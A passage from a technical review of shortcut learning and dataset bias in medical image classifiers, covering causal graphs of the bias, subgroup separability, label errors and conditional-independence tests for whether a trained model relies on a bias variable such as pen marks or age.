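as well as the arrow D → X for the visible effects of the collapse itself. A model trained on these images can learn to look for drains. This is of little use to a doctor, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports results consistent with this. A classifier trained on 24,000 images reached 0.85 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without, on the ranking score that Clark and colleagues used. Doctors are more likely to drain large collapses, which are also easier to see, so the gap alone does not prove that the classifier used the drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) makes a more direct comparison using MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Among images without a pneumothorax, those with a drain still received higher average confidence than those with no drain. If the labels are right,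 the size of the collapse cannot explain this difference.

Some mediators are worth using. For example, a disease may affect the image through a symptom that will be just as informative in future patients. Kavak and colleagues let the modeller exempt such variables, but the modeller cannot identify them from the shape of the path.

### Cues that come from data collection

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data*, give a more specific model of how collecting images can tie an irrelevant cue to the label. The label depends only on a true signal, D, which the input contains along with the cue, B:

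Y ← D → X ← B

B and D are independent when people use the classifier, but the way the images were collected adds the arrow D → B in the training data.

For example, dermatologists sometimes draw a scale beside a skin lesion that they suspect is malignant, because growth is a warning sign. The lesion's characteristics are the signal and the scale is the cue. A classifier could learn to associate the scale with cancer, and then underestimate the danger of a melanoma that has no scale beside it because nobody has found it suspicious yet.

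The other example is a driver assistance system that uses a camera to estimate the risk of aquaplaning. Its developers can photograph safe roads anywhere, but driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so they photograph those at a special facility. The standing water is the signal, and the location, which determines the background, is the cue. A model that learned to recognise the facility might report a low risk on a flooded motorway.

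The arrow from D to B represents the developers' decisions, not an effect of water on where people take photographs. Reimers and colleagues defend its direction with the example of a dataset of cats and dogs. People include an image because it shows a cat or a dog, and they accept an imbalance in fur colour if necessary, but they would not badly distort the ratio of cats to dogs to correct the colours. One could also draw the aquaplaning example as a collider, in which the water and the location jointly determine whether an image enters the dataset. Both graphs allow the same dependence between water and background.

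*On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) describes a collection of COVID-19 images whose youngest patient was 20. In early COVID-19 research, some researchers took their images without COVID-19 from a hospital dataset of children aged five or under. A model could tell the two sets apart by recognising a child's chest. It might also do so from the image borders alone, which a neural network in earlier work had used to identify an image's source with over 90% accuracy. Kavak and colleagues note that when a cue and a label coincide perfectly, as age and diagnosis do in such a combination, their influence cannot be separated using the data alone.

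Reimers and colleagues also describe a case that their model does not fit. An employer wants to predict how long employees will be absent from work without penalising women for pregnancy. Here B is sex, which influences the absences themselves. The dependence between sex and absence will still exist when the employer uses the system, because it is not a by-product of data collection. The objection to relying on it is that it would be unfair.

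### Disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation

Sensitive attributes such as sex, race and age may affect a diagnosis for good or bad reasons. To distinguish the ways they can do so, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) divides the image, as Jones and Glocker do, into features due to the condition (X_D) and features due to the sensitive attribute (X_A). In a skin photograph, for example, X_D might be the appearance of the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin.

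The simplest graph of an unbiased dataset has two separate pieces:

A → X_A

X_D ← D → Y

No path connects X_A to the label, so the dataset satisfies what they call the no-bias criterion:

Y ⊥ X_A | X_D

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so the criterion restates the equation from Jones and Glocker. Adding any one of three arrows generally violates the criterion.

| Disparity | Added arrow | What differs between groups | Open path |
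|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A → D | How common the condition is | X_A ← A → D → Y |
| Presentation | A → X_D | How the condition looks | X_A ← A → X_D ← D → Y |
| Annotation | A → Y | How people or software label the condition | X_A ← A → Y |

**Prevalence.** Holding X_D fixed does not block the first path, because an image rarely reveals the condition with certainty. In the skin clinic, 10% of lesions in younger patients and 30% in older patients are melanomas. Suppose a certain appearance is three times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions, at any age. A lesion with this appearance is then a melanoma with probability 0.25 in a younger patient and 0.56 in an older one. A model could therefore improve its predictions by using signs of age, such as wrinkles.

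Jones and colleagues consider this acceptable when the difference in prevalence is real and will persist. Their example is predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, the same task in which Kavak and colleagues treat age as a source of bias. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because age is a genuine risk factor, but a dataset that combined old patients with young volunteers would exaggerate its importance.

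In the misleading example, a model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Patients enter the dataset only if they can reach a dermatology clinic, and access to healthcare differs between racial groups. If members of one group could see a dermatologist only when a lesion looked alarming, cancer would be more common in that group's images than in its lesions overall. The dependence between group and cancer would then come from selection, through A → S ← D.

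**Presentation.** On the second path, X_D is a collider, so holding it fixed opens the path. The same appearance then implies a different probability of disease in each group. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and 80% of those with the disease have a shadow on their scans. The shadow also appears in 10% of healthy people in the first group and 40% in the second, perhaps because tissue is denser in the second group. Someone with a shadow has the disease with probability 2/3 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, so including the group as an input would improve a model's predictions.

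Jones and colleagues give breast cancer as a legitimate case because it looks different in men and women due to natural differences in breast density. In their misleading case, hospitals in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. A model could identify the hospital from traces the scanner leaves in the image and adjust its predictions to the local referral policy. Those predictions would be wrong wherever that policy did not apply.

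**Annotation.** The third path goes directly from the attribute to the label. If every diseased person's image showed the disease plainly, but a quarter of the diseased people in one group were labeled "healthy", a perfect model would learn to give diseased people in that group a 0.75 probability of disease and all other diseased people a probability of 1.

Doctors sometimes have good reason to label similar images differently. Osteoporosis and diseases that look like it become more or less likely with age, so a doctor may give different diagnoses to two patients of different ages whose images show the same features. As an example of misleading differences in labels, Jones and colleagues describe a hypothetical language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. An image classifier could then learn to associate the scanners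 of Spanish-speaking hospitals with the mistaken labels.

Bias can enter a dataset through its labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that automated labels in a breast MRI dataset were biased against younger patients. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives an example from criminal justice, in which race does not affect whether people commit crimes but does affect whether their crimes are reported and prosecuted. A model trained on prosecutions would then learn patterns in reporting and prosecution as well as in crime.

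To decide whether a path is legitimate, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which people will use the model and asking whether the path would still exist there. They acknowledge that this guide is simplistic and that the answer can require medical knowledge and ethical judgement.

### One dataset, several explanations

Different mechanisms can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans and that half of each hospital's patients are ill. At the first hospital, a shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and all the labels are correct. The second hospital's records look like this:

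| | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 370 | 130 |
| No shadow | 130 | 370 |

One explanation is an annotation disparity. The shadows are just as reliable as at the first hospital, but the software that labels patients from the second hospital's reports gets a random 20% of the labels wrong. It correctly labels 360 of the 450 ill patients with a shadow as ill and wrongly labels 10 of the 50 healthy patients with a shadow as ill, so 370 of the 500 patients with a shadow are labeled ill.

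The other explanation is a presentation disparity. All the labels are correct, but the hospital has an older scanner, which shows a shadow in 74% of ill patients and 26% of healthy ones. This also gives 370 ill patients with a shadow and matches every other number in the table.

A model that fits the data perfectly will give a patient with a shadow at the second hospital a 0.74 probability of illness. If the scanner is to blame, this is correct. If the software is to blame, the true probability is 0.9, and someone needs to relabel the data. Rebalancing the dataset would not help, because both hospitals already have equal numbers of "ill" and "healthy" labels. Preventing the model from recognising the hospital would give every patient with a shadow a probability of 0.82. That would improve predictions at the second hospital if its labels were wrong, but worsen them at both hospitals if the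 labels were right.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models reading chest X-rays wrongly gave the label "no finding", meaning no sign of disease, more often to patients from historically underserved groups, and concluded that the models systematically underdiagnosed these patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that differences in age and disease prevalence could produce similar gaps. In one of the datasets, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women over 40 and 9% of both Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it applied to 15% of White women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women. A model that applies a single threshold to everyone will tend to give the label wrongly more often in groups where it is more common.

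If prevalence explains the gap, developers can resample the data or adjust the thresholds. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the labels would be wrong, and Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so it could not show which explanation was right. If the test labels were faulty, a model's underdiagnoses would count as correct and its detections of missed disease would count as errors. Bernhardt and colleagues argued only that the experiment could not establish that the models were unfair, not that the models were fair.

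Kavak and colleagues argue that the remedy need not depend on the mechanism, because a single independence requirement deals with confounders, colliders and unwanted mediators if the relevant variables have been measured. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, likewise found that one training method reduced reliance on misleading cues in text whether the cues came from the label, a confounder or selection. Both approaches require someone to decide first which cues are unwanted. Kavak and colleagues also use a single variable for the condition and its label, so their graph cannot represent labelling errors that differ between groups.

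A single observational dataset is generally not enough to tell hidden confounding from selection. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) shows how data from several settings can sometimes distinguish them. When a hidden confounder changes between two settings, the change appears only in the variables that the confounder directly influences. When the selection rule changes, the effect appears both in the variables on which selection depends and in their causes. The method assumes that such changes are rare and independent of one another. It also needs a causal graph of the measured variables, which researchers must know or estimate from the data.

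## How training carries dataset bias into a model

A clinic that buys a classifier sees its predictions but not the data used to train it. To find out whether bias in that data affects the predictions, an auditor has to extend the causal graph from the dataset, through training, to a new patient.

### The graph of supervised learning

Reimers and colleagues drew this extension in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, the paper with the boxes and crosses. Their graph begins with the ground truth, meaning the true class of an example and the distribution of images that belong to that class. Four steps lead from there to a prediction:

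1. Sampling from the ground truth produces the training set.
2. The training function computes the weights W from the training set.
3. Sampling from the ground truth again produces a new case, which has a value of the bias variable B and many other features.
4. The inference function computes the prediction Ŷ from W and the features of the new case.

The graph therefore has three routes to the prediction:

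ground truth → training set → W → Ŷ

ground truth → other features → Ŷ

ground truth → B → Ŷ

The input X consists of the bias variable B and the other features. The arrow from B to the prediction Ŷ is the uncertain one, because it exists only if the trained model uses B. Even without that arrow, B and Ŷ will usually be dependent, because the ground truth is a cause of both. Holding the ground truth fixed blocks the other two routes between B and Ŷ, which makes it possible to test for the arrow.

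Chance also affects the weights. Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, writes training as W = T(training set, U), where the exogenous variable U covers the random numbers a neural network starts from and the random order in which it receives the examples. Two networks trained on the same images can therefore use different cues, such as different patterns in the boxes and crosses. Some training methods involve no randomness, such as that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set as its weights and labels a new case by looking up the most similar training examples.

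Training and inference are computer programs, so this part of the graph is much better known than the part that links age to disease. Reimers concludes that the weights, W, have no hidden common cause with any other variable. In practice, W can have more causes than the graph shows. For example, Nauta and colleagues started with a network others had trained on different pictures and adjusted only its final layers, so a second dataset also influenced the weights.

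The graph as drawn takes the training set and the new case from the same ground truth, which suits a test on held-back images. Dataset bias matters when the two sources differ. For the skin clinic, we can give each source its own marking habits:

old marking habits → training set → W → Ŷ ← X ← new marking habits

The old habits can influence a prediction only through the weights. A mark on the new photograph can influence it only through the input.

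### What the clinic's model learns

Suppose developers train a model on the clinic's records, using age (A) and the pen mark (B) as inputs, and it fits the data perfectly. It predicts P(Y=1 | A, B), the proportion of melanomas among lesions with the same values of A and B. Of every 100 older patients, 21 have a marked melanoma and 7 have a marked benign lesion, so the model gives an older patient with a marked lesion a score of 21/28 = 0.75. The other scores follow in the same way.

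| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Older patient | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Younger patient | 0.4375 | 0.036 |

At this clinic every score is correct, and a test on held-back records would find no fault.

A second clinic has the same kind of patients, but its doctors never draw on the skin, so the lack of a mark gives no information about the lesion. The model gives all the older patients there a score of 0.125, although their risk is 0.3, and all the younger patients 0.036, although their risk is 0.1. The scores are too low because the weights still reflect the first clinic, where an unmarked lesion was usually one that a doctor had examined and found harmless.

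If both clinics order a biopsy whenever the score exceeds 0.2, the first clinic tests every patient with a pen mark and finds 70% of the melanomas. The second tests nobody and so misses every melanoma, whereas with the correct scores it would test all its older patients, who have three quarters of the melanomas. Searching the second clinic's photographs for pen marks would not reveal the bias, because it is in the model's weights.

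### Changing one photograph or changing the dataset

The graph contains marks in two places, so "removing the mark" can refer to two different interventions.

Changing the mark on a new photograph while keeping the model's weights fixed shows how the existing model responds to marks. For example, adding a mark beside an older patient's lesion raises her score from 0.125 to 0.75.

The other is to change the training data and train a new model. The developers could redraw the marks at random, so that they had no relation to melanoma. The new model's scores would be 0.3 for older patients and 0.1 for younger ones, whether or not the new photograph had a mark. Comparing the two models shows what the link between marks and melanoma in the old data contributed to the predictions.

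Confusing the two can harm patients. If the first clinic erased the marks from its new photographs but kept the old model, the model would score every lesion as unmarked, and the clinic would miss as many melanomas as the second clinic.

How the developers break the link also matters. Suppose they discard marked melanomas until marks are equally common among melanomas and benign lesions in each age group. Of every 100 older patients, this leaves 9 unmarked melanomas, 1 marked melanoma and all 70 benign lesions. Marks no longer carry information about the disease, so a retrained model's scores would not depend on them. But the model would score every older patient at 10/80 = 0.125, as low as before, because the developers have removed two thirds of the melanomas.

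Nauta and colleagues carried out both interventions on the ISIC images. They replaced the coloured patches in benign test images with computer-generated skin and pasted patches into malignant ones, without retraining their classifier. After they excluded images in which a pasted patch covered part of the lesion, 361 of 492 remained. The pasted patches significantly increased the number of malignant lesions that the classifier labelled benign. The researchers separately replaced the patches throughout the training set and trained a new classifier. Replacing the patches keeps every image, so it avoids the distortion from discarding cases.

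### Attributes missing from the input

Developers often leave sensitive attributes such as age, sex or race out of a model's input. The model may still recover them from an image. In Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, the explanation starts from a rule of probability:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

The left side is what a perfectly fitted model predicts from image x. The right side averages the predictions it would make for each group a, weighted by the group's probability given the image, p(a | x). This weight measures subgroup separability, or how well the image reveals a person's group.

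Suppose the skin clinic's model receives photographs without the patients' ages, and the lesion's appearance gives no information about the disease. If a photograph with a mark clearly shows that the patient is older, the score is still 0.75. If the photograph makes it 80% probable that the patient is older, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.4375 = 0.6875. If the mark is the only evidence of age, every marked lesion scores 0.636, the overall proportion of melanomas among marked lesions.

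Separability also determines which groups faulty labels harm. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a quarter of the ill people in one group are labelled "healthy". For an image whose true probability of disease is 0.6, a model that can infer the group from the image will predict 0.45 for the mislabelled group and 0.6 for the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will miss the disease only in the mislabelled group. If the image contains no information about the group, the model will predict the average, 0.525, for both groups, which is above the cut-off. But for an image with a true probability of 0.55, it would predict 0.48 for both groups and miss the disease in both. An auditor comparing the groups would then see no gap, although the faulty labels had harmed both.

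Jones and colleagues measured separability by training classifiers to predict people's groups from five sets of medical images. The table gives the results on the ranking score that Clark and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Images | Attribute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Sex | 0.642 |
| Skin | Sex | 0.723 |
| Skin | Age | 0.803 |
| Retina | Age | 0.812 |
| Skin | Skin type | 0.891 |
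| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Age | 0.920 and 0.930 |
| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Race | 0.936 and 0.951 |
| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Sex | 0.980 and 0.986 |

Jones and colleagues then gave a random 25% of the positive cases in one group a negative label, trained disease classifiers on the altered data, and tested them on the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was one of the X-ray datasets, where both groups lost accuracy when the groups were defined by sex. They suspect that the model learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples for each rule.

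The pattern fits the theory, but all six results above 0.9 come from chest X-rays, so something else about X-rays or those datasets might explain it. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* by using a single collection of 192,090 mammograms. Their classifier distinguished dense from non-dense breast tissue. They divided the images either by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly, or into random groups, which it could not identify at all. In one group at a time, they changed the label from dense to non-dense for 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories.

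Altering labels in images from Fujifilm scanners, which produced 2.7% of the images, reduced the proportion of dense breasts that the model recognised from 0.923 to 0.750 for Fujifilm and hardly changed it for the other manufacturers. Altering labels in one of three equal random groups instead left the proportion at about 0.91 in every group. The second dataset contained far more wrong labels but did less harm because the model could not link the errors to an identifiable group.

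Those figures depend on how Stanley and colleagues chose the cut-off for calling a breast dense. They set it so that 10% of the non-dense breasts in a separate validation set would count as dense. If the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels, some correctly recognised dense breasts look like false alarms, and the cut-off rises to keep the rate at 10%. This made the greatest difference when the errors were in the labels of images from Hologic scanners, which produced 89% of all the images. The model recognised 89.8% of the dense breasts in that group when the cut-off was based on correct labels, but only 51.8% when it was based on faulty ones. Bias can therefore reach a diagnosis through the cut-off as well as through W, and a graph of the whole system needs an arrow for each.

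*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that outline structures in an image, likewise finds that separability determines whether faulty labels produce a gap between groups or a general loss of performance. It also reports that faulty labels pushed the groups further apart in the model's internal representation. Jones and colleagues had seen something similar in their classifiers. When they retrained only the last layer to predict people's groups, they found that the models trained on faulty labels had encoded more group information where the images contained more of it. The models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two.

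The same reasoning applies to bias variables other than sensitive attributes. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) screens a dataset for variables that are both informative about the label and detectable in the image. Detectability is easy to overestimate when a variable is correlated with the label. As a check, the researchers added an invented artefact to the records, correlated it with malignancy, and left the images unchanged. Networks still predicted the artefact from the images well above chance, because they recognised malignant lesions and the artefact was correlated with malignancy. The apparent detectability vanished when the researchers measured how much the networks' predictions revealed about the artefact among lesions with the same label.

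Pavlak and colleagues also added real artefacts to skin images, trained models on them, and tested the models on a set where the artefacts' link with malignancy was reversed. Among artefacts equally informative about the label, the more detectable ones tended to reduce performance more. In the original images, they were most concerned about the source of the photograph, followed by skin type, rulers and purple ink marks.

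### How strong the link is and how long training lasts

The clinic's first model uses only age and the mark, so the mark always improves its predictions. Photographs usually show the lesion as well. If the lesion's appearance were enough to determine the diagnosis, the mark would not improve a perfectly fitted model's predictions. A real network might still use the mark, at least for a while, because marks are easier to recognise than melanomas.

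In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) studied when such a shortcut persists. They simulated videos of eight kinds of event and trained a network to predict the accompanying sound, which depended on the event and its distance but not on the appearance of the objects. In the training videos, each kind of event had its own appearance with a set probability and a random one otherwise. The researchers made the appearance easier to read than the event, then tested the network on videos in which the two were unrelated. The table gives the network's squared error on those test videos, with one column for each probability used in training.

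| Length of training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At 0.99, fewer than one training video in a hundred had an appearance that didn't match its event. The network still relied heavily on appearance after 400 steps, but by 6,000 steps, training on these few exceptions had almost eliminated the error. At 1.00 there were no exceptions, so predicting from appearance gave exactly the same training error as predicting from the event. Nothing in the data favoured using the event, and longer training made the network's reliance on appearance worse.

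More training helps below 1.00 because the event fully determines what the video can reveal about the sound. It would not help the skin clinic's first model, because the doctors' mark contains information that age does not, even though the link is much weaker there, with only 70% of melanomas marked. Longer training would only bring that model's scores closer to 0.75 and 0.125.

A perfect link does not always produce a shortcut either. When Xu and colleagues made the event easier to read, the error at 1.00 fell from 0.263 to 0.003. Enlarging the network from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters did not reduce it. When they linked only half of the events to an appearance, the network failed on those events and did well on the rest. The patches in the ISIC archive are a partial link of this kind. The archive contains no patched melanomas, so longer training cannot give a network an example that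 contradicts the rule.

The correlation at which a cue becomes harmful varies between experiments, so no single value marks a dataset as safe. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes networks trained with an added cue to sort small photographs into ten classes. When the cue's correlation with the class rose from 0.5 to 0.95, accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 58.5%, and at 1.0 it was 10.2%, about the same as guessing. At 0.95, recovery from the shortcut also depended on weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. The shortcut persisted if the penalty was too weak, and the network learned little if it was too strong. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language-model agents learned by trial and reward when to use a search tool. They began to search needlessly in response to an irrelevant formatting cue if at least 80% of the training examples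 with that cue called for a search, but rarely did so at 70% or below.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small neural network learns the shortcut first in one simple problem. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input usually matches the answer by itself. The network learns the third input exponentially fast, and this slows its learning of the other two. If examples where the third input doesn't match the answer are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

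When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule too. But it also keeps the shortcut. One part of the network computes the rule while another still responds to the third input, so low error on exceptions does not show that the bias variable has stopped influencing the prediction.

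## Testing whether a trained model uses a bias variable

A hospital that has bought a skin-lesion classifier can rarely retrain it or read its weights, but it can run the classifier on photographs with known diagnoses. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Reimers and colleagues proposed a test that requires only this kind of access. For each photograph, the auditor records the bias variable B, the label Y and the prediction Ŷ, then checks whether B and Ŷ are dependent among photographs with the same label.

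### From dependence to use

The test uses Reichenbach's common cause principle. If two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. Reimers and colleagues apply this principle to B and Ŷ in three steps.

1. *Rule out an effect of the prediction on the feature.* The classifier computes Ŷ from a photograph that already exists, so Ŷ cannot cause B.

2. *Rule out a common cause.* In the graph of supervised learning, only the ground truth influences both B and Ŷ. Comparing photographs with the same true label blocks that route.

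3. *Draw the conclusion.* If B and Ŷ are still dependent, B must be a cause of Ŷ. Only the trained model could connect them, so the model uses B.

Suppose the skin clinic has a model whose only input is whether a lesion has a pen mark. It gives marked lesions a score of 0.636 and unmarked ones 0.077. Older patients' lesions are marked more often, so they score 0.234 on average, compared with 0.166 for younger patients. An auditor who compared only these averages might wrongly conclude that the model uses age.

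Within each class, the difference in average score between age groups disappears. Doctors mark 70% of melanomas at any age, so melanomas average 0.469 in both age groups. Benign lesions average 0.133 in both. Age and score are independent given the label, so the test correctly finds that the model doesn't use age. It also correctly finds that the model uses the mark, since a marked melanoma scores 0.636 and an unmarked one 0.077. If the developers added age to the inputs and fitted the model perfectly, melanomas would average 0.56 in older patients and 0.32 in younger ones, and the test would detect that the model uses age too.

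Independence is weaker evidence than dependence, because a feature's effects on a model's scores can cancel out. Suppose half of all melanomas are large, and marks are equally common on large and small ones. A model scores unmarked melanomas 0.8 if they are large and 0.4 if they are small, but swaps the two scores for marked melanomas. Adding a mark would then change every melanoma's score, yet marked and unmarked melanomas would have the same distribution of scores. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such effects.

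### The first experiments

Reimers and colleagues first tried the test on their network for telling boxes from crosses, where all seven candidate patterns had an r² above 0.97 with the output. They measured how strongly each pattern appeared in each image and computed its partial correlation with the output, which is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of the class. Images of the same class differ only in random pixel noise, so within a class only the pattern the network uses should vary with its output. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a dependence at least as strong, was 0.000 for the pattern the network used and between 0.384 and 0.980 for the other six. With a threshold of 0.05, the test identified only the correct pattern.

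They also tested a classifier that recognises 80 kinds of everyday object. During training, its developers had randomly flipped images left to right, which should have made horizontal position less useful than vertical position. They found that the classifier used horizontal position for 10 kinds of object and vertical position for 51.

A third experiment shows why a negative result can be hard to interpret. Two species of sparrow differ mainly in their yellow and white head markings, but the test found no sign that a bird classifier used the size or colour of either marking. This did not surprise Reimers and colleagues, because neural networks often rely on features that people struggle to understand. But they had only 120 photographs, which may have been too few to reveal a dependence.

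### Twenty-three skin-lesion outputs

In 2021, Reimers and colleagues applied the test to skin-lesion classifiers based on two successful designs. They trained nine models of the first design to recognise melanoma and six to recognise seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They also built a smaller version of the second design, a competition winner, with a separate output for each of eight diagnoses. Together, these models gave 23 outputs to examine.

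Because no single test of conditional dependence suits all data, they used three and counted a feature as used if at least two agreed.

- **Partial correlation** subtracts the class average from both the feature and the prediction, then measures how well a straight line relates what is left. The researchers shuffled the values 1,000 times and called a result significant if it exceeded 99% of the shuffled ones. This test misses nonlinear relationships.

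- **The fast conditional independence test (FCIT)** uses decision trees, which predict a value through a series of yes-or-no questions. It checks whether adding the feature to the label improves predictions of the model's output. It can detect nonlinear relationships but has known failure cases.

- **The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC)** also starts by subtracting class averages. It then checks whether images that are similar in the feature tend to be similar in the prediction.

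For m images, the HSIC statistic is

HSIC = tr(K_B H K_Ŷ H) / (m − 1)²

where K_B and K_Ŷ are tables of the similarities between every pair of images, H centres the tables, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The result depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance, which the auditor has to choose. The tables also grow with the square of the number of images, so the researchers used a random 1,000 images.

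Reimers and colleagues began with four control features that should have little or no relevance to diagnosis: the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis, its position in the ISIC archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to its outline. Testing each feature against 23 outputs gave 92 combinations. They report that the majority vote indicated use of the feature in only two, both involving position in the archive. Their table of individual results contains a third, in which two tests flagged random symmetry for the output that recognises vascular lesions.

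The results for the bias variables were very different. The table shows how many of the 23 outputs each test flagged, counted from the published results.

| Bias variable | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Sex | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Coloured patches | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

By majority vote, skin colour influenced two of the nine melanoma models, all six keratosis models and six of the competition design's eight outputs. The researchers measured skin colour from a small square in the corner of each photograph, so the measurement may also reflect lighting or the camera.

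They also examined features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. All nine melanoma models used the lesion's asymmetry and the shape of its border, and none of the keratosis models used either. This contradicts their 2020 experiment, in which a classifier of the same design used symmetry to recognise keratosis (p = 0.022) but not melanoma (p = 0.632). The earlier experiment used a different set of images, a different test and a different way of scoring symmetry, any of which might explain the reversal.

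### When the three tests disagree

The finding for the patches is the most secure, since all three tests flagged them for 15 outputs. The result for age depends mainly on partial correlation and HSIC. For sex, HSIC flagged 12 outputs and partial correlation flagged only one.

HSIC may have reported dependence too often. It flagged 12 of the 92 control combinations, compared with four for FCIT and one for partial correlation. At the 1% significance level, an accurate test would give about one false positive in 92. Some of the 12 may be real dependences, however. Symmetry about a random axis is a rough measure of asymmetry, which the melanoma models did use, and images from the same source have consecutive positions in the archive.

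Another possible reason is how the test accounts for the label. Suppose the feature and the score vary independently within each class. Each lies one unit above or below the class average among benign lesions, and three units above or below it among melanomas. Once the classes are pooled, a large deviation in one always accompanies a large deviation in the other. Partial correlation would correctly find no association, because the positive and negative deviations cancel out. HSIC could detect the shared difference in spread and indicate that the model uses the feature.

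*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives a similar example. With two classes, the error is easy to avoid by shuffling the values separately within each class. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes this as the usual method. Reimers and colleagues instead describe shuffling all the values together.

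HSIC flagged the number of distinct structures in a lesion, such as streaks and globules, for 20 outputs, while partial correlation flagged it for only four. The researchers suggest that a lesion with many structures is harder to classify but no more likely to belong to any particular class. If so, the feature affects how decisive the scores are rather than pushing them in one direction. But a difference in spread between the classes could produce the same disagreement between the two tests, even in a model that did not use the structures.

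### Later applications

Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, applied the method to networks that judge from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. They replaced partial correlation and FCIT with two other nonlinear tests and used a version of HSIC designed for conditional dependence. As a control, they included a network trained only on unrelated photographs and found that it used none of the eight features they tested.

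Both cauliflower models used the diameter of the plant's head, which farmers also rely on, even though leaves often hide the head. The original model also used the date of the photograph, but an adjusted version, which reversed the predictions judged unreliable, did not. With only 194 test images, the tests may have missed a weaker dependence on the date.

Penzel and colleagues also plotted the average prediction against each feature within each class, which shows the direction of a relationship as well as whether one exists. They point out that such a plot is not a counterfactual, so it does not show how the prediction for one plant would change if that feature changed.

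Brain-imaging research has separately tested for the same independence. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduced the "partial confounder test", whose null hypothesis is that a model's predictions are independent of a confounder given the true value of what it predicts. Applied to models trained on brain-connectivity data from 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounders and showed that established methods of removing confounding sometimes failed.

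*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses this test alongside a "full confounder test", whose null hypothesis is that the confounder entirely drives the predictions. Rejecting the first test's null hypothesis suggests that the confounder influences the predictions, and rejecting the second's suggests that something else does too. Rejecting both therefore suggests that the model relies only partly on the confounder, which is more informative than just calling it "biased".

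### Dependence without use

Inferring that a model uses B from the dependence between B and its predictions assumes that the label accounts for every connection between B and the other features in the photograph. Reimers and colleagues build this assumption into their graph by dividing the image into the feature of interest and all the features independent of it. In 2021 they acknowledged that features with a recognisable meaning are not so cleanly separated.

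Suppose half of the clinic's melanomas are thick and half are thin, and that doctors mark 90% of the thick ones and 50% of the thin ones. Overall they still mark 70%. A model ignores the pen marks and judges thickness from the lesion's appearance, giving thick melanomas a score of 0.9 and thin ones 0.5. Of every 100 melanomas, 45 are thick and marked, and 25 are thin and marked, so the average score of a marked melanoma is

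(45 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5) / 70 = 0.757

Only 5 of the 30 unmarked melanomas are thick, so their average is 0.567. The mark and the score are dependent given the label, and the test reports that the model uses the mark. Yet drawing or erasing a mark would never change a score. The open path is

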